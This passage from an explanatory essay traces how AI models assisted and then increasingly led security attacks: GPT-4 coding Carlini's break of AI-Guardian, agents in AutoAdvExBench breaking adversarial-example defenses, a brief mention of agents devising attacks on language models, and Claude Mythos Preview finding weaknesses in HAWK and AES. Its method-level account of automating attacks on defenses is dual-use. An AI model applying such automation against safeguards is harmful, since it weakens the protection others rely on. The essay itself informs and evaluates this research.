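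Three other texts from 2023 on language models and security don't cite the paper. The most surprising omission is from *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy*, for which Yao, Duan and colleagues (2023) collected 281 papers and filed 54 of them under offensive uses. They concluded that relatively few researchers use language models to conduct attacks, and Carlini's paper would have been an example of such work. Carlini was a coauthor of *Identifying and Mitigating the Security Risks of Generative AI* (Barrett, Boyd and colleagues, 2023), which doesn't cite the paper either, but it reports on a workshop held in June 2023, before he posted the paper. Four texts are too few to show how rare such citations are, but nothing in them suggests that security researchers quickly adopted the paper as a standard example of an AI-assisted attack.

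The third text that leaves it out, *GPT-4 May Accelerate Finding and Exploiting Novel Security Vulnerabilities* (Kran, Balesni and colleagues, 2023), describes an experiment on how much GPT-4 helps a novice, which Carlini's case couldn't show. The team spent two days at a hackathon trying to find flaws in ordinary software. A beginner asked ChatGPT to pick targets and plan the work, then spent most of the time installing and learning the tools it recommended, and found no new flaw. In a separate test, GPT-4 failed to locate any of up to ten known flaws in Drupal, a program for running websites. It was much better at guessing what the functions in a decompiled program do. The team estimated a tenfold speedup on this task but didn't verify the guesses. As in the AI-Guardian transcript, the model was most useful for work that someone had already defined.

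Press coverage overstated GPT-4's role. Tech Newsday's *GPT-4 breaks AI-guardian defense with natural language prompts* (2023) reports that Carlini directed GPT-4 "to create an attack method", but the transcript shows that Carlini created the methods and GPT-4 coded them.

Other papers cite Carlini's paper simply because it broke a defense. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of AI agents, cites it in a footnote as one of the sources for the statement that later work had broken more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses. The footnote doesn't mention that a language model wrote the code, even though the benchmark tests whether language models can break defenses.

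Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, cites the AI-Guardian paper as a joke. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy had accepted another weak defense, SABRE, and he wrote that readers might mistake it for the flawed one from the year before. He used GPT-4 again, this time as a reviewer. He gave it the 2019 checklist and a screenshot of the SABRE paper, and asked for one thing that suggested a flawed evaluation. GPT-4 identified SABRE's reported accuracy of about 93% at a perturbation budget of 0.5, which is impossible because that budget is enough to turn any picture solid gray. It also pointed out that accuracy on a speech dataset was 83.57% normally and up to 95.68% under attack. Carlini told GPT-4 which paragraph or figure to look at and checked both answers himself.

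SABRE's developers kept revising their code, and Carlini attacked each of four versions by changing one line, so there was little attack code for a model to write this time. In the last version, PGD was raising the classifier's accuracy, so he put a minus sign in front of the step size, and accuracy fell to 4%.

At least one group seems to have missed Carlini's break of AI-Guardian. *A Novel Approach to Guard from Adversarial Attacks using Stable Diffusion* (Meleti, Pittala and Puligundla, 2024) proposes an extension of AI-Guardian without citing Carlini's paper. The group had first rerun a standard attack, which succeeded only 1% of the time on MNIST.

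### "90% solutions"

Carlini gave his own view of the result in a December 2023 talk at ACSAC, a computer security conference. One slide of the talk, *Computer security in the age of large language models*, reads "GPT-4 is good enough at coding to break published adversarial example defenses". The claim is only about coding, and on the next slide he adds that models don't have to do everything end to end.

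His thesis was that in many areas of computer security, a solution that is 90% right is good enough. People traditionally use computers to repeat monotonous tasks perfectly, but he argued that language models have something like intuition and can sometimes get most of the way through a hard task. Besides coding, his examples were reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does), bug finding, and spear phishing (writing a fraudulent message to target a particular person). He also urged the audience to look for problems that nobody could have tackled before, and predicted that refusing to use language models would come to sound like preferring pencil and paper.

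The argument is strongest for tasks where a failed attempt matters little. A phisher loses almost nothing when one message fails, and a bug finder can raise many false alarms if someone can test each one quickly. The AI-Guardian attack is also easy to test, since anyone can run it and count the pictures that fool the defense. But the last 10% of that attack was essential, and it took an expert to notice errors like the reversed sign. The talk did not establish how often a model could finish such a job alone.

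### The same job without the expert

AutoAdvExBench was built to measure this. One of its five authors is Florian Tramèr, who had pointed Carlini to AI-Guardian. An agent (a language model that can run code and act on the results) receives a defense's source code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 pictures. It has to return altered pictures that fool the defense. Nobody tells the agent what is wrong with the defense or corrects the agent's code.

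Carlini and colleagues searched for defenses in 612,495 papers, nearly everything posted to a large preprint server in ten years. Automatic filters cut these to 1,652 candidates, and the researchers chose 211 that had public code and differed enough from each other. They couldn't get the code for most of these to run, even after a few hours' work on each, usually because it needed obsolete libraries or lacked instructions. The remaining 46 papers gave them 51 implementations, since some papers describe several defenses and some defenses have more than one implementation.

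They added 24 "CTF-like" defenses from a self-study course. The name comes from "capture the flag" contests, in which players practice on systems designed as puzzles. These 24 are also published defenses, but with code rewritten to be as simple and easy to analyze as possible. Comparing the two sets shows how much of the difficulty comes from messy code.

An attack counts as successful if it reduces accuracy to less than half of what the defense achieves on unaltered pictures, so a defense that is 90% accurate on unaltered pictures would count as broken at 44%. This threshold is fairly lenient, and Carlini's attack on AI-Guardian would have met it easily. Carlini and colleagues also warn that a successful attack in the benchmark doesn't prove the original defense insecure, because they may have run the defense with poor settings.

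General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defenses. The researchers then built a specialized agent that works through four steps, which they took from the way a human expert attacks a defense:

1. Write a function that takes a picture and returns the defended model's scores (a "forward pass").
2. Make that function differentiable, so that it has useful gradients. If a defense rounds every pixel, for instance, the gradient is zero almost everywhere, and the agent has to find a smooth substitute for the rounding.
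3. Run the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step along the gradient, to check that the gradient points somewhere useful.
4. Extend this to many steps, which gives PGD.

The March 2025 preprint reports the number of real-world defenses, out of 51, on which each model completed each step. GPT-4o and o1 are from OpenAI, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is from Anthropic.

| Step completed | GPT-4o | o1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
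| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forward pass | 12 | 18 | 31 |
| Differentiable | 9 | 14 | 22 |
| FGSM | 6 | 9 | 13 |
| PGD | 5 | 3 | 11 |

Most of the failures came before the agent had attacked anything. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of these models on real code, couldn't produce a working forward pass for 20 of the 51 defenses, and couldn't make the function differentiable for another nine. Once it had a working FGSM attack, it almost always got PGD to work too.

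Better ideas wouldn't have helped much at that stage. Some of the defenses already had published breaks, and giving the model the paper describing the break didn't significantly raise its success rate. This looks like the opposite of the AI-Guardian case, where GPT-4 did well once Carlini had explained the attack. The code probably explains the difference. For most of Carlini's conversation with it, GPT-4 was attacking its own small copy of AI-Guardian, which was much closer to a CTF-like exercise than to real research code.

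GPT-4 struggled to convert AI-Guardian's real weights from TensorFlow and needed Carlini's help, which the agents in the benchmark didn't have. Sixteen of the benchmark's defenses used TensorFlow 1, and no model in the preprint broke any of them. The models spent most of their time on failed calls to functions that don't exist in that version.

Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) presented the final version at ICML, a machine learning conference, in July 2025, with results for newer models:

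| | CTF-like defenses broken | Real-world defenses broken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

Claude Opus 4 was barely better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the clean exercises, but it broke more than twice as many defenses on real code. CTF-like tests can therefore exaggerate what a model can do in practice and hide the progress from one model to the next. These scores are from mid-2025, and current models may do much better.

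Even a 13% success rate could be useful to an attacker, because the attempts in the preprint cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defense, depending on the model. At those prices, someone could run an agent on every published defense and keep the attacks that worked. This reasoning applies Carlini's argument for imperfect solutions to his own field.

The benchmark gives a success rate over dozens of defenses, which a single case can't. It also removes most of the concern that Carlini chose an easy target, since the researchers selected defenses that had working code and differed from each other. But it still relies on some human expertise, because the four steps follow an expert's method. It also leaves out the most inventive part of the AI-Guardian attack, which was extracting the defense's secrets. Carlini had to do this first, whereas the benchmark's agents can read the whole defense.

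### When the model supplied the idea

*Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents devised new algorithms for attacking language models, and that these outperformed existing ones. The agents therefore contributed the kind of idea that Carlini had supplied in 2023.

A result in cryptography shows more clearly how the division of labor had changed. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Digital signatures let a recipient check who sent a message. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and the US standards agency NIST was considering it as a standard that would stay secure against quantum computers.

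HAWK's security relies on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in such a lattice could use it to attack the scheme, but they hadn't settled whether anyone could find one in HAWK's lattice. Mythos Preview found one. Like Carlini's attack, this one builds on published work, but here the experts hadn't known that the remaining step was possible.

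For HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme, the estimated cost of recovering the key fell from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to regain their expected security, which removes much of HAWK's appeal. According to The Hacker News (2026), the HAWK team helped verify the result. The team later withdrew the scheme. Wetmore (2026), in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, sees this as evidence that NIST's evaluation process works, since the flaw was found before anyone depended on the scheme.

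The researcher working with Mythos Preview had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattice cryptography. Anthropic says the researcher helped only with project management, such as advising the model on how to keep track of its ideas and which software libraries to use to check them. Two copies of the model developed the key idea together. One dismissed it too early as infeasible, the other found a way to make it work, and they exchanged messages until they agreed. The model then wrote a complete test of the attack.

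Finding, developing and checking the attack with this much independence took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model usage. Carlini doesn't give a cost for his experiment, but a conversation of about 25 messages can't have cost more than a tiny fraction of that. The two targets are also very different, because Carlini expected to break AI-Guardian before he started, while nobody knew whether HAWK had a flaw of this kind.

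Mythos Preview needed even less technical help with Anthropic's second result, though it did need encouragement. The result concerned AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The 128-bit version of AES scrambles data in ten rounds, and cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to learn how much security margin it has. Mythos Preview made the best attack on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster, though the attack is still completely impractical and doesn't affect the full cipher. At first the model wouldn't work on the problem because it considered an improvement impossible. The researcher told it to look for something new, and later sent three substantive messages over three days, mainly to stop it from settling for easy findings or switching to another cipher. GPT-4 had the opposite fault in 2023, when it carried out contradictory instructions without objecting.

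The hardest part of the AES work for the humans was checking the result. The model developed the attack in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The HAWK attack was easier to check because they could run all of it and see whether it recovered a key, just as Carlini could count how many pictures fooled AI-Guardian. The AES attack requires far too much data and computing to run, so the researchers had to follow the mathematics. Neither was a cryptographer, so they also lacked the kind of expertise that had let Carlini catch GPT-4's mistakes.

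HAWK and AES are successes that Anthropic chose to publish, so they don't show how often such attempts fail. CryptanalysisBench, which researchers from Anthropic and several universities released in July 2026, gives a better idea of the failure rate. It has 191 tasks, and The Hacker News reports that the five models tested broke between 65% and 86% of the schemes in its easier tier. Each model broke between six and twelve of the full-strength schemes in the harder tier.
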